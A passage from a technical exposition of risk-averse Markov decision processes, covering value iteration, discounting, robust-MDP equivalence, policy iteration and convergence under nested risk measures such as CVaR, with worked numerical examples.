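The stopping rule for ordinary value iteration accepts v once a further iteration changes it by at most ε(1 − γ). The rule carries over unchanged because its proof uses only the contraction. In the exit chain with ε = 0.01, it accepts the 33rd iterate under the expectation, with a true error of 0.005, and the 66th under CVaR at level 0.5, with a true error of 0.0096. The rule is about twice as strict as necessary under the expectation. It has no slack under CVaR, where the error in v is always exactly ten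 times the change made by the further iteration.

Value iteration can converge even when its limit is sensitive to small errors in the model. Suppose value-at-risk replaces CVaR. Because the process leaves with probability 0.1, the next state's value counts as zero at any level up to 0.1 and as v(1) at any higher level. The limit jumps from 1 to 10 as the level passes 0.1. Value iteration converges on both sides of the jump, but a small error in the estimate of p can change the answer tenfold.

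### What happens without monotonicity or translation invariance

The mean plus one standard deviation is not monotone, though it satisfies the other three axioms: translation invariance, convexity and positive homogeneity. In the exit chain with p = 0.1, the value of the next state is v(1) with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. For positive v(1), its mean is 0.9v(1) and its standard deviation is 0.3v(1), so its risk is 1.2v(1). A certain cost of v(1) is always at least as large as this random cost, but its risk is only v(1).

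With γ = 0.9, the recursion is

v(1) ← 1 + 0.9 × 1.2v(1) = 1 + 1.08v(1),

and the iterates from zero grow without limit. The eighth is 10.6, which is already more than the process could cost on any path, since staying in state 1 forever has a discounted cost of 10. The hundredth is about 27,500.

Changing the starting value does not help, because there is no fixed point. For nonnegative v, the equation is v = 1 + 1.08v, whose only solution, −12.5, is negative. For negative v, the standard deviation is −0.3v, so the equation becomes v = 1 + 0.54v, whose only solution is positive.

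Lowering the discount factor γ below 1/1.2, or about 0.83, restores convergence on this chain. When there are actions to choose, the limit may still not be the smallest nested risk, because the argument for minimising one stage at a time also relies on monotonicity. The mean-semideviation with λ = 1, which counts only deviations above the mean, avoids both problems. It is monotone and assigns the next state a risk of 0.99v(1), so value iteration converges to 9.17 at rate 0.891.

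Without translation invariance, a risk measure can amplify future costs faster than discounting shrinks them. Suppose the decision maker measures risk by an insurance premium equal to 130 per cent of the expected cost. This rule is monotone, convex and homogeneous, but it assigns a sure cost of 1 a risk of 1.3. In the exit chain, the recursion becomes 1 + 0.9 × 1.3 × 0.9v(1) = 1 + 1.053v(1), which diverges because the surcharge applies at every step and exceeds the discounting. The contraction proof needs only one side of translation invariance, namely that a sure extra cost of d adds at most d to the risk, but under this premium it adds 1.3d.

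### Discounting the risk or discounting the costs

Homogeneity plays no part in the contraction, but it settles where the discount factor belongs. There are two natural ways to discount a nested risk. One can discount the risk of everything still to come at each step:

c(x₀) + γR( c(x₁) + γR( c(x₂) + … ) ).

Or one can first discount each cost back to the start, as an accountant would, and then apply the nested measure:

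c(x₀) + R( γc(x₁) + R( γ²c(x₂) + … ) ).

If R is homogeneous, γR(v) = R(γv), so applying the discount factor inside or outside R gives the same result. Every coherent measure is homogeneous, so this holds for CVaR, mean-CVaR and the expectile.

For the entropic measure the expressions differ, and discounting the costs can make the optimal policy non-stationary. The second expression multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ. The entropic risk of this scaled cost with parameter β equals γᵗ times the entropic risk of the original cost with parameter βγᵗ. Effective risk aversion therefore fades over time, and the best action in a given state may depend on the time. Shen and colleagues report that Chung and Sobel proved in 1987 that optimal policies for the entropic measure may be non-stationary under this form of discounting.

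A repeated choice shows the effect. In every period, the decision maker either pays 3 for certain or accepts an independent gamble that costs 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The gamble's mean is 2, so a risk-neutral decision maker always accepts it. With β = 0.15, its entropic risk is 3.52, and the certain payment is better. If γ = 0.9 and the decision maker discounts the costs, the effective parameter falls by a tenth each period:

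| Period | Effective parameter | Entropic risk of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 3.52 | pay 3 |
| 4 | 0.109 | 3.06 | pay 3 |
| 5 | 0.098 | 2.94 | gamble |
| Distant future | close to 0 | close to 2 | gamble |

The optimal plan is to pay in each of the first four periods and gamble in every later one, even though every period offers the same choice. If the decision maker discounts the risk instead, the parameter stays at 0.15 and paying is optimal in every period.

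For this reason, Shen and colleagues discount the risk in their general theory. Their fixed point then defines a stationary optimal policy for every monetary measure, and when the measure is homogeneous, discounting the costs gives the same result. *A Note on a New Class of Recursive Utilities* (Asienkiewicz and Jaśkiewicz, 2017) shows that an optimal stationary policy also exists on a general state space when the entropic measure is applied recursively in the discounted problem.

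Moving γ inside the risk measure, to give c(x,a) + R(γv|x,a), produces another criterion. Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove that this operator is also a γ-contraction, since if v and w are d apart, γv and γw are γd apart before the risk measure is applied. For the entropic measure, discounting inside with parameter β gives the same nested risk as discounting outside with parameter γβ. The decision maker is therefore slightly less risk-averse than when discounting outside with β, but by the same amount at every step, and the optimal policy can still be stationary.

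In the exit chain with p = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the operator's fixed point is 8.14 when γ is outside the entropic measure and 7.95 when it is inside. The total discounted cost has an entropic risk of 6.87 and a mean of 5.26. Discounting each cost back to the start also gives 6.87, because nesting the entropic measure leaves the risk of a total unchanged.

Jonnalagadda and colleagues bound these gaps for a fixed policy. In the risk-averse case, the value with γ outside is never below the value with γ inside, and exceeds it by at most γβ/2 times the largest variance of the next state's value under the original transition probabilities and a range of versions tilted towards high costs. Moving γ changes a single step by an amount proportional to γ(1 − γ), and adding up errors over the horizon contributes a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which cancels the 1 − γ. In the exit chain, the bound is 1.28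 and the actual difference is 0.18.

The worst-case bound on the gap between the nested entropic risk with γ outside and the entropic risk of the total cost grows like 1/(1 − γ)³ as γ approaches 1. The bound is also loose in the exit chain, where it gives 19.6 and the actual gap is 1.27. Someone who wants the entropic risk of the total cost can compute it exactly by dynamic programming with the parameter βγᵗ at step t, but the resulting policy changes over time.

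### Unbounded costs

Queues, inventories and debts can grow without limit, and so can their costs. The sup norm of the value function is then infinite, so the contraction proof, which measures distances in that norm, no longer applies. The standard remedy for expected costs is a weighted sup norm, ‖v‖_b, defined as the supremum of |v(x)|/b(x) over all states x, where the weight function b satisfies b(x) ≥ 1 and grows with the size of the state. An unbounded function has a finite weighted norm if it grows no faster than a multiple of b.

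Shen and colleagues carry this method over to risk maps. For a coherent measure, their theorem has two main conditions:

- The cost |c(x,a)| is at most a constant times b(x).
- The drift bound R(b|x,a) ≤ m·b(x) holds for every state and action, with m at least 1 and below 1/γ.

T is then a contraction with modulus γm in the weighted norm. When there are infinitely many actions, the theorem also assumes that the set of actions in each state is compact, the cost is lower semicontinuous in the action, and the risk map is continuous in the action. These conditions ensure that a best action exists.

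The proof shows where the other axioms return. Let d = ‖v − w‖_b, so that v is at most w + d·b. The gap d·b is no longer a constant, and translation invariance cannot take it out of the risk map. Convexity and homogeneity together imply that the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks, which gives

R(v|x,a) ≤ R(w|x,a) + d·R(b|x,a) ≤ R(w|x,a) + d·m·b(x).

If the measure is not coherent, Shen and colleagues impose the drift bound on a coherent upper bound of R instead, which can be a much stronger condition. For example, a small change in the cost of one outcome can change the entropic measure almost as much as if that outcome were certain, when the other costs make that outcome dominant. The coherent upper bound of the entropic measure is therefore the worst case, so the drift bound requires the weight to grow by at most a factor m in every outcome of positive probability.

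Even for coherent measures, the drift bound must hold for R and not only for the expectation. For example, suppose a debt x costs x per period, and each period it is multiplied by 1.5 with probability 0.2 and by 0.9 otherwise. A weight proportional to the debt has a mean growth factor of 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.02. With γ = 0.9, the modulus is 0.918, and the expected discounted cost is finite, at about 12.2 times the initial debt. But CVaR at level 0.8 averages only the worst fifth of outcomes, and in all of these the debt grows by a factor of 1.5. The factor γm is then 1.35, so the contraction bound fails.

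In this example, the bound fails and value iteration does diverge. If v is k times the debt, one application of T replaces k with 1 + 1.35k, so the nested risk is infinite for every positive debt. The risk-averse problem is therefore ill-posed, even though the risk-neutral problem with the same model and discount factor is well-posed.

Reducing the risk aversion, the discount factor or the growth of costs can restore the contraction. With γ = 0.9, the growth factor under the risk measure must stay below 1/0.9, or about 1.11. CVaR meets this condition at levels below about 0.43, and so does mean-CVaR at level 0.8 if the mean has a weight η above about 0.81. Keeping CVaR at level 0.8 requires γ below 2/3. If the cost grew only like the fourth root of the debt, a weight function of the same order would grow by a factor of 1.107 in the bad outcome, and the modulus with γ = 0.9 would be 0.996.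 Value iteration would converge, but it would take more than 1,700 iterations to guarantee that the error falls by a factor of a thousand.

*Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) also covers unbounded costs, for general state and action spaces and a broad class of risk measures. The weighted norm is still a maximum over states. Learning methods often use a mean-square norm to measure errors instead, in which a risk map can enlarge distances even when it is non-expansive in the sup norm.

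## The Bellman operator as a worst-case expectation

The contraction proof needs only a monetary risk measure, but efficient computation usually needs more structure. For a coherent measure, the risk map is the largest expectation of v over a risk envelope U(x,a), a set of distributions built from P(·|x,a). The operator therefore becomes

(Tv)(x) = min over a of { c(x,a) + γ max over q in U(x,a) of Σ q(y)v(y) },

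where the sum runs over the next states y. Yu, Haskell and Xu (2017), in *Approximate Value Iteration for Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes*, write T both ways and use whichever form suits the argument. The min-max form connects risk-averse control to game theory and to robust optimisation. It also explains why some standard algorithms for MDPs carry over and others fail.

### A game with an opponent who moves second

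In state x, the decision maker chooses an action a. An opponent sees x and a and picks a distribution q from U(x,a). The next state is then drawn from q. The decision maker incurs c(x,a) at each step, and the opponent tries to maximize the discounted total. The value of this game is V_R, the fixed point of T.

The opponent's choice for one state-action pair does not restrict its choice for any other, so it can announce a complete plan in advance without doing worse. Let q* be the plan that gives each pair a distribution maximising the expectation of V_R. In the ordinary MDP with transition probabilities q*, the Bellman operator maps V_R to TV_R = V_R, so V_R is the smallest expected discounted cost in that MDP. A risk-averse decision maker therefore acts like a risk-neutral one who believes a more pessimistic model, but q* depends on V_R, so that model can't be written down before the problem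 is solved.

For the exit chain with p = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and CVaR at level 0.05, the expected cost in the pessimistic model is the nested value, 6.79. The real process still follows the original probabilities, so the average discounted cost over many runs would be 5.26.

Because the opponent sees the action first, the decision maker gains nothing by randomising. This changes if the risk measure also covers the randomness in the action, as in *Computational Methods for Risk-Averse Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (Çavuş and Ruszczyński, 2014). The opponent can then distort the action probabilities too, but must do so before the action is drawn. Çavuş and Ruszczyński note that a randomised policy can then be strictly better than every deterministic one, although for mean-CVaR some deterministic policy is always optimal.

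### Robust MDPs

In a robust MDP, the decision maker knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some uncertainty set, and minimises the largest expected cost over that set. The set is sa-rectangular if it restricts the transition probabilities for each state-action pair separately. Grand-Clément shows that an MDP with a nested coherent risk measure is equivalent to an sa-rectangular robust MDP with uncertainty sets U(x,a). The converse also holds, since the largest expectation over any set of distributions satisfies all four axioms. Algorithms for either problem therefore apply to the other.

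*Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust MDPs, describes how researchers extended this link. Osogami examined it in 2012 for exponential utility, the criterion behind the entropic measure. In 2022 Bäuerle and Glauner examined it for spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaR at different levels.

The CVaR of the total cost also has a worst-case form, but Grand-Clément shows that its uncertainty set is not rectangular. The limit of 1/(1 − α) applies to a whole path instead of a single step, so an opponent who uses it up early has none left for later transitions, and the maximisation can no longer be done separately for each state.

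### Finding the worst distribution

For CVaR at level α, the envelope lets each probability grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − α). A short procedure finds the worst distribution:

1. Sort the next states from the highest value of v to the lowest.
2. Go down the list, giving each state its maximum probability P(y|x,a)/(1 − α), until the total would pass 1.
3. Give the state at that point whatever probability remains, and all later states zero.

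No other distribution in the envelope gives a higher expectation. If a distribution gave a state some probability while a higher-valued state was below its maximum probability, moving probability to the higher-valued state would raise the expectation.

The table shows this for five possible next states at α = 0.75, where the maximum factor is 4. It also gives the worst distributions for mean-semideviation with λ = 1 and for the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) at the same α. EVaR is a coherent risk measure whose envelope contains every distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from P is at most −log(1 − α).

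| Value of next state | Original probability | Worst for CVaR | Worst for mean-semideviation | Worst for EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.58 |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.225 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Expected value | 9.25 | 25 | 13.4 | 31.3 |

For mean-semideviation, the worst distribution can be found without sorting. If s is the original probability of a value above the mean, it multiplies the probability of each such value by 1 + λ(1 − s) and every other probability by 1 − λs. In the table s is 0.5, so the factors are 1.5 and 0.5. For EVaR, the worst distribution is proportional to P(y|x,a)exp(θv(y)), and a one-dimensional search finds the θ (about 0.123 here) at which the divergence equals its limit.

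With CVaR, an iteration takes little more computation than a risk-neutral one. The order of the next states depends only on v, so one sort is enough for all state-action pairs. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and no zero transition probabilities, a risk-neutral iteration takes 10 million multiplications, and the sort adds about 10,000 comparisons. If the cost also depended on the next state, each of the 10,000 pairs would need its own sort, for a total of about 100 million comparisons.

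A general coherent risk measure has no such shortcut. Each state-action pair requires solving a convex programme, which maximises a linear function over a convex set. This example would require 10,000 such programmes per iteration, each with up to 1,000 variables.

### Evaluating a fixed policy

The loss of linearity matters more for other algorithms. With the expectation, the value of a fixed policy π solves v = c_π + γP_πv, where c_π and P_π are the costs and transition probabilities under π. This is a linear system with one unknown per state, and standard elimination solves it exactly.

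With a coherent measure, the corresponding equation still contains the opponent's maximum:

v(x) = c(x,π(x)) + γ max over q in U(x,π(x)) of Σ q(y)v(y).

When the policy is fixed, the opponent still chooses the distributions, so evaluating the policy means solving an MDP in which the opponent maximises cost. Iterating the policy's Bellman operator converges at rate γ, but takes many iterations when γ is near 1.

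Çavuş and Ruszczyński also evaluate a policy with a convex programme, which in the discounted case minimises the sum of v(x) over all states subject to v(x) ≥ c(x,π(x)) + γR(v|x,π(x)). Because R is monotone, every feasible v is at least the policy's true value in every state, so the smallest feasible v is that value. The set of feasible v is convex because R is convex.

For mean-semideviation and CVaR, extra variables make this programme linear. For CVaR, the minimisation formula introduces a threshold ξ for each state and an excess variable for each possible transition. With 1,000 states and no zero probabilities, that adds about a million variables to the original thousand.

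### The linear programme for the optimal value

In a risk-neutral MDP, a linear programme finds the optimal value function V directly. It maximises the sum of v(x) subject to v(x) ≤ c(x,a) + γE[v(y)] for every state and action. The inequality is the reverse of the one used for maximising reward because the decision maker minimises cost. V is the largest function that satisfies these constraints.

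Replacing E with a coherent risk measure R gives v(x) ≤ c(x,a) + γR(v|x,a). Because the convex function R is on the larger side of the inequality, the set of feasible v is in general no longer convex. Consider a cost-free state x that leads to y or z with probability 0.5 each, where y and z both cost 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.9 and CVaR at level 0.5, the constraint for x is v(x) ≤ 0.9 max(v(y), v(z)). The values (9, 10, 0) and (9, 0, 10) for x, y and z are both feasible, but their average (9, 5, 5) is not, since 9 exceeds 4.5.

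The problem is still well-posed, and V_R is its solution and only local maximum. If v is feasible, then v ≤ Tv, and by monotonicity every function w on the line segment from v to Tv satisfies w ≤ Tv ≤ Tw. Moving from v towards Tv stays feasible and increases the sum, unless v is already V_R. But that move is a step of value iteration, so the programme gives no faster way to find V_R.

The loss is more serious when there are too many states to store v. Approximate linear programming then restricts v to combinations of a few chosen functions. A move towards Tv usually leaves this restricted set, so the argument against local maxima no longer applies. Yu and colleagues give approximate linear programming as their example of a standard technique that does not suit risk-aware MDPs, because the problem is non-convex, and develop sampling versions of value iteration instead.

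For a risk-seeking measure such as an expectile with τ below 0.5, R is concave. The programme for the optimal value is then convex, because both the decision maker and the second player minimise.

### Policy iteration with Newton steps

Policy iteration needs a new method for evaluating policies, but its improvement step stays the same. If v is the current policy's value, then by monotonicity, switching to the actions that minimise c(x,a) + γR(v|x,a) never raises the nested risk in any state.

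Ruszczyński proposed a Newton method for discounted problems in 2010, and Çavuş and Ruszczyński extended it to undiscounted ones. Newton's method solves an equation by repeatedly replacing a curved function with its tangent. The function R has kinks where the order of the next states' values changes. It has no unique tangent at those points, but the worst distribution for the current v gives a tangent to use. Each step finds that distribution for every state, holds it fixed and solves the resulting linear system for the next v.

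A fixed distribution is one possible plan for the opponent, so the solution of each linear system is at most the policy's true value. Çavuş and Ruszczyński prove that the solutions never decrease and that they converge to the true value from any starting point. For CVaR and mean-semideviation, the envelope has finitely many corners, and one of them is always a worst distribution. The method therefore reaches the exact value in finitely many steps if it always picks a corner.

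In the exit chain with CVaR at level 0.05, two steps are enough to find the exact value. At v = 0 every distribution has the same expectation, so the first step may use the original distribution, and solving the linear system gives 5.26. Staying in state 1 is now the worse outcome, so the opponent raises its probability to 0.947. Solving the second linear system gives the exact value, 6.79. Value iteration needs 44 iterations to reduce the error to a thousandth of its initial value.

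It is tempting to fix the decision maker's action at the same time as the opponent's distribution, which would eliminate the inner loop. This can fail. In state 1, let action A cost 2 and stay in state 1, while action B costs nothing and leads to state 1 or state 2 with probability 0.5 each. State 2 costs 1 per step forever, so its value is 10 when γ = 0.9. With CVaR at level 0.5, the equation for state 1 is

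v(1) = min{ 2 + 0.9v(1), 0.9 max(v(1), 10) },

and its solution is 9, using action B. Starting from v(1) = 0, however, A looks better (2 against 9), and fixing A gives v(1) = 20. At 20, B looks better (18 against 20) and its worst next state is state 1. Fixing both gives v(1) = 0.9v(1), so v(1) returns to 0 and the cycle repeats forever. Policy iteration avoids the cycle by letting the opponent finish optimising before the decision maker switches. From action A, with value 20, it moves to B, evaluates B correctly as 9 and stops.

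Çavuş and Ruszczyński tested these methods on a small credit-card model with invented data. A bank decides when to raise the credit limits of three types of customer, and every account eventually ends in closure or default. The model has nine active states and undiscounted costs, and the risk measure is mean-semideviation. The table shows the range of results over eleven values of λ from 0.025 to 1.

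| Method | Main iterations | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 525 to 1,354 | not reported |
| Policy iteration with Newton steps | 3 or 4, with 2 to 6 Newton steps each | 0.35 to 0.47 |
| Policy iteration with convex programmes | 3 or 4 | 0.09 to 0.13 |

At λ = 1, value iteration took 1,231 iterations, while policy iteration took three rounds with 11 Newton steps in total. The convex programmes were three to six times faster than the Newton steps, but part of that gap may come from the implementation, because the Newton version solved an optimisation problem for each state to find the worst distribution instead of using the explicit formula for mean-semideviation given earlier.

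Counting iterations exaggerates the advantage of policy iteration, because a Newton step takes more computation than an iteration of value iteration. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and no zero probabilities, solving one linear system takes about 333 million multiplications, as many as 33 iterations of value iteration. Eleven Newton steps would therefore take as much computation as about 370 iterations. Value iteration needs only 66 iterations to reduce the error bound by a factor of a thousand at γ = 0.9, but 688 at γ = 0.99. Policy iteration is therefore most useful when discounting is weak or absent.

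### Where the equivalence stops

The equivalence with robust MDPs is mathematical, but the two uncertainty sets usually have different origins. In a robust MDP, the set typically represents uncertainty about the transition probabilities, so it should shrink as data accumulate. A risk envelope starts from probabilities that the decision maker trusts, and more data do not shrink it because its size reflects the decision maker's attitude to risk.

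In the exit chain, suppose the decision maker estimates the exit probability at 0.1 from observed transitions and uses a 95 per cent confidence interval as the uncertainty set. With 100 observations, the lower end of the interval is about 0.041 and the worst-case discounted cost at γ = 0.9 is 7.30. With 10,000, the lower end is 0.094 and the cost is 5.41. The nested CVaR at level 0.05 is 6.79 in both cases, and would be the same if the decision maker knew the exit probability exactly.

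The envelopes of CVaR and EVaR also exclude any next state that has probability zero in the original model. If the model omits a possible breakdown, no level of α protects against it, whereas a robust MDP can include it in the uncertainty set. Han and colleagues keep the two concerns separate by applying one risk measure to the next state and another to the uncertain model.

Monetary measures that are not coherent cannot be written as the largest expectation over a set. For a convex measure without homogeneity, the opponent may choose any distribution q, but the measure's dual form subtracts a penalty that depends on q. With the entropic measure, the best q is proportional to P(y|x,a)exp(βv(y)), so it can be computed without sorting or searching. Grand-Clément calls models with such penalties soft-robust, and *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* describes them as regularised robust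 MDPs. Since R is still convex, the convex programme for evaluating a fixed policy remains valid.

Value-at-risk is the smallest worst-case cost that the decision maker can secure by first discarding a set of outcomes with total probability at most 1 − α. This adds a move to the game, because even with a fixed policy the decision maker must choose which outcomes to discard before the opponent moves. Value iteration converges as before, but policy evaluation now contains both a minimum and a maximum. It is therefore no longer a convex programme, and the proof that the Newton steps converge does not apply.

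## Total cost without discounting

When a problem ends on its own, as when a robot reaches its destination, the natural objective is often the total cost up to that point, with γ = 1. The contraction proof then gives only ‖Tv − Tw‖ ≤ ‖v − w‖, so the iterates need not approach one another. In general, no smaller factor works in the sup norm, because adding a constant to v adds the same constant to Tv. This also means that if v is a fixed point, so is v + k for every constant k.

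For expected costs, the classical approach is to assume a goal, a cost-free state that the process never leaves, and to fix its value at zero. An MDP is transient if every stationary policy reaches the goal with probability one from every state. In a finite transient MDP, there are numbers n and s < 1 such that, under any policy, the probability of not reaching the goal within n steps is at most s. Two value functions that agree at the goal give different n-step costs only on paths that have not reached it. Their distance is therefore multiplied by at most s after n applications of B, so value iteration converges geometrically.

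With a coherent risk measure, the opponent changes the probability of missing the goal at every step, so bounding that probability under the true model is no longer enough.

### The exit chain without discounting

With an exit probability of p, the expected total cost from state 1 is 1/p. CVaR at level α raises the weight on staying, and the recursion becomes

v(1) ← 1 + min(1, (1 − p)/(1 − α)) v(1).

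If α is below p, the iterates converge to (1 − α)/(p − α). Otherwise the weight on staying is 1, each iteration adds 1 to the value, and the total risk is infinite. Çavuş and Ruszczyński use this chain to show that the nested risk can be infinite even though the process is certain to reach the goal.

For p = 0.1, the weights and totals are as follows. The last column gives the number of iterations, starting from zero, needed to reduce the error to a thousandth of its initial value.

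| Risk measure | Weight on staying | Total risk | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 0.9 | 10 | 66 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 0.947 | 19 | 128 |
| CVaR, α = 0.09 | 0.989 | 91 | 626 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 or more | 1 | infinite | never |
| Mean-CVaR, η = 0.5, α = 0.8 | 0.95 | 20 | 135 |
| Expectile, τ = 0.8 | 0.973 | 37 | 253 |
| Mean-semideviation, λ = 1 | 0.99 | 100 | 688 |

Near the threshold, the total risk is very sensitive to the model's parameters. At α = 0.09, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.095 doubles it from 91 to 182.

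Nesting the risk measure causes the divergence. In the exit chain, the CVaR of the total cost at level 0.1 is only 11, the average length of the runs that last at least two steps. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, list possible unboundedness among the drawbacks of nested measures and apply the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) to the total instead. The EVaR of the exit chain's total cost at level 0.1 is about 15.

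Su and colleagues prove that a stationary policy is optimal for the EVaR of the total cost in a transient MDP. With γ = 1, the parameter β of the underlying entropic measure stays constant over time, whereas it shrinks when costs are discounted. The entropic risk of the total cost can be infinite, and in the exit chain it is infinite once β reaches about 0.105. EVaR stays finite because it minimises over β, and small values of β give a finite risk.

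### Risk-transient models

To guarantee a finite nested risk, Çavuş and Ruszczyński require the process to reach the goal quickly enough under every distribution the opponent can choose. Fix a stationary policy π. At each step, the opponent picks a distribution from the risk envelope for every state, and may pick differently at different steps. Let sⱼ(x) be the largest probability it can achieve that the process, starting in x, is still outside the goal after j steps. A finite model is risk-transient under π if there is a constant K such that

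s₁(x) + s₂(x) + … + s_N(x) ≤ K

for every state x outside the goal and every N. It is uniformly risk-transient if one K works for all stationary policies. For infinite state spaces, Çavuş and Ruszczyński state the condition in a weighted norm. With the expectation the opponent has no choice, and the definition reduces to a classical condition that Pliska introduced for transient models.

In the exit chain with p = 0.1 and α = 0.05, sⱼ = 0.947ʲ. These probabilities sum to 18, and adding the first step's cost gives the total risk of 19. At α = 0.1, every sⱼ equals 1, so no K exists.

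If a policy is risk-transient, the nested risk of its infinite cost stream is finite and is the only solution of the policy's equation that is zero at the goal. If risk-transience holds uniformly, the optimality equation also has a unique solution, and the minimising actions in that equation form an optimal stationary policy.

The model is risk-transient if the MDP is transient and every distribution in the envelope gives positive probability to each next state that is possible in the true model. The opponent can then make the route to the goal less likely but cannot block it. Mean-CVaR with η > 0 meets the condition on the envelope, as do mean-semideviation with λ up to 1 and the expectile with τ below 1. The resulting risk can still be very large. In the exit chain with α ≥ p, mean-CVaR gives 1/(ηp), which is 1,000 for η = 0.01 and p = 0.1.

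CVaR alone can remove any group of next states whose total probability is at most α. A finite model therefore violates risk-transience exactly when some set of states outside the goal has the property that, from every state in it, the process leaves the set with probability at most α. One can look for such a set by starting with all states outside the goal and repeatedly deleting any state from which the process leaves the remaining set with probability above α. If no states remain, the model is risk-transient. The same procedure checks all policies at once if it deletes a state only when every action there meets this condition.

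The test therefore depends on the chance of progress at each step. A robot that advances along a corridor with probability 0.9, and otherwise stays where it is, passes at every level below 0.9, regardless of the corridor's length. A machine that runs until it breaks down, which happens with probability 0.001 per day, fails at every level of 0.001 or more.

Risk-transience is not always necessary when costs are negative. If state 1 of the exit chain has a cost of −1 per step, CVaR at level 0.5 doubles the exit probability to 0.2, as in the discounted case, and the total risk is −5. The model is not risk-transient, because the envelope still contains the distribution under which the chain never leaves state 1, but the opponent does not choose that distribution because staying lowers the total cost.

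### Monotone convergence

Çavuş and Ruszczyński prove that value iteration converges by using monotonicity in place of a contraction. Suppose the model is uniformly risk-transient, all costs are non-negative and v₀ = 0. The proof has four steps:

1. The first iterate, v₁ = Tv₀, is at least v₀, because it contains only non-negative costs.
2. Applying T to both sides preserves the inequality, so the iterates never decrease.
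3. The optimal value V_R is at least v₀. Applying T repeatedly gives vₙ ≤ V_R, so the iterates have a finite limit.
4. T is continuous, so the limit is a fixed point, and the only fixed point with value zero at the goal is V_R.

If all costs are non-positive, the iterates decrease to V_R instead. For non-negative costs, Çavuş and Ruszczyński also assume that the envelope varies continuously with the underlying distribution, because they minimise over randomised actions. With finitely many deterministic actions, T is continuous without this assumption.

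The same argument covers other starting functions that are zero at the goal. If v₀ ≤ Tv₀, the iterates increase to V_R, and if v₀ ≥ Tv₀, they decrease to it. In the credit-card model described earlier, which has both profits and losses, the iterates were not monotone at first but soon became so, which guaranteed convergence.

The theorem gives no rate. In a finite model, however, uniform risk-transience also implies a contraction in a weighted norm. Let b(x) be the largest expected number of steps from x to the goal when the decision maker and the opponent both try to delay arrival. Uniform risk-transience makes b finite, and it satisfies

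b(x) = 1 + max over a and q in U(x,a) of Σ q(y)b(y),

where the sum runs over states y outside the goal. If v and w agree at the goal and differ by at most d·b(x) elsewhere, then Tv and Tw differ by at most d(b(x) − 1). T is therefore a contraction in the norm with weight b, and its modulus is 1 − 1/b_max, where b_max is the largest value of b. Value iteration converges geometrically from any starting function that is zero at the goal, whatever the signs of the costs.

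For the exit chain at α = 0.05, b(1) is 19 and the modulus is 18/19, or 0.947, which matches the actual rate. With actions to choose, the bound can be pessimistic, because b is calculated as if the decision maker wanted to delay.

*Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones* (2026) proves geometric convergence for the entropic measure under another condition, finite-step cost observability. This roughly means that every state other than the cost-free one must generate costs within a fixed number of steps.

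### When reaching the goal is not enough

In a stochastic shortest-path problem, the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest total cost when moves have random outcomes. In *Risk-Averse Stochastic Shortest Path Planning* (2021), Ahmadi, Dixit and colleagues study this problem with nested coherent measures and non-negative costs. They assume that, under every policy, the process has a positive probability of reaching the goal within τ steps. This assumption concerns only the true model, and in a finite MDP it amounts to ordinary transience.

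They derive from it an upper bound of τC/(1 − s) on the total risk, where C is the largest cost and s is the largest probability of missing the goal for τ steps. The exit chain is a counterexample. With p = 0.1, τ = 1 and C = 1, the bound is 10, but the nested CVaR is 19 at level 0.05 and infinite at level 0.1. Their theorem that value iteration converges to a finite optimal value from any non-negative start fails for the same reason.

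The proof goes wrong when it changes from the true distribution to the worst one. It multiplies the true probability of missing the goal by the density of the worst distribution, then drops the density as if it could not increase the product. In the exit chain at level 0.1, the true probability of staying for k steps is 0.9ᵏ and the density is 1/0.9ᵏ, so their product is 1.

The theorem holds if its assumption is replaced with uniform risk-transience and the starting function is zero at the goal. The bound also becomes correct if s is the largest probability of missing the goal that the opponent can achieve. For the exit chain at level 0.05, the bound is then 1/(1 − 0.947), or 19.

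The counterexample does not invalidate every calculation in the paper. Ahmadi and colleagues planned routes for a simulated rover on grids with obstacles. Nested risk can be finite on these grids if the opponent cannot keep the rover from the goal. On the 10-by-20 grid, the computed total cost was 38.35 for the expectation, 47.36 for CVaR at level 0.3 and 49.03 for CVaR at level 0.7. When some obstacles were randomly displaced, the rover collided in 58 of 100 simulated runs under the expectation, 21 under CVaR at level 0.3 and 15 under CVaR at level 0.7.

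Uğurlu (2018), in *Robust Optimal Control Using Conditional Risk Mappings in Infinite Horizon*, avoids the problem by assuming that at least one policy has finite nested risk, though others may have infinite risk. Costs must be non-negative but may be unbounded. The exit chain meets the assumption at level 0.05 but not at level 0.1, so the result does not apply to it at level 0.1. Here too, reaching the goal with probability one does not guarantee finite risk.

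Uğurlu proves that the iterates starting from zero increase to the smallest non-negative solution of the optimality equations. His main theorem is for γ < 1, but in a finite model the monotone argument also works with γ = 1. No iterate can exceed the optimal risk, so if the iterates grow without bound, the optimal risk is infinite. If the limit is finite, it is a fixed point, and the nested risk of following its minimising actions for N steps is at most the limit, because the remaining terminal value is non-negative. The limit is therefore the optimal value.

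Without uniform risk-transience, the limit of value iteration can depend on the initial value. Suppose that in some state the decision maker can either wait at no cost or enter the goal at a cost of 1. The optimal cost is 0, but every v between 0 and 1 satisfies the equation v = min(v, 1). Value iteration therefore gives the correct answer if it starts at 0 but stays at 0.5 if it starts there.

### Selling an asset

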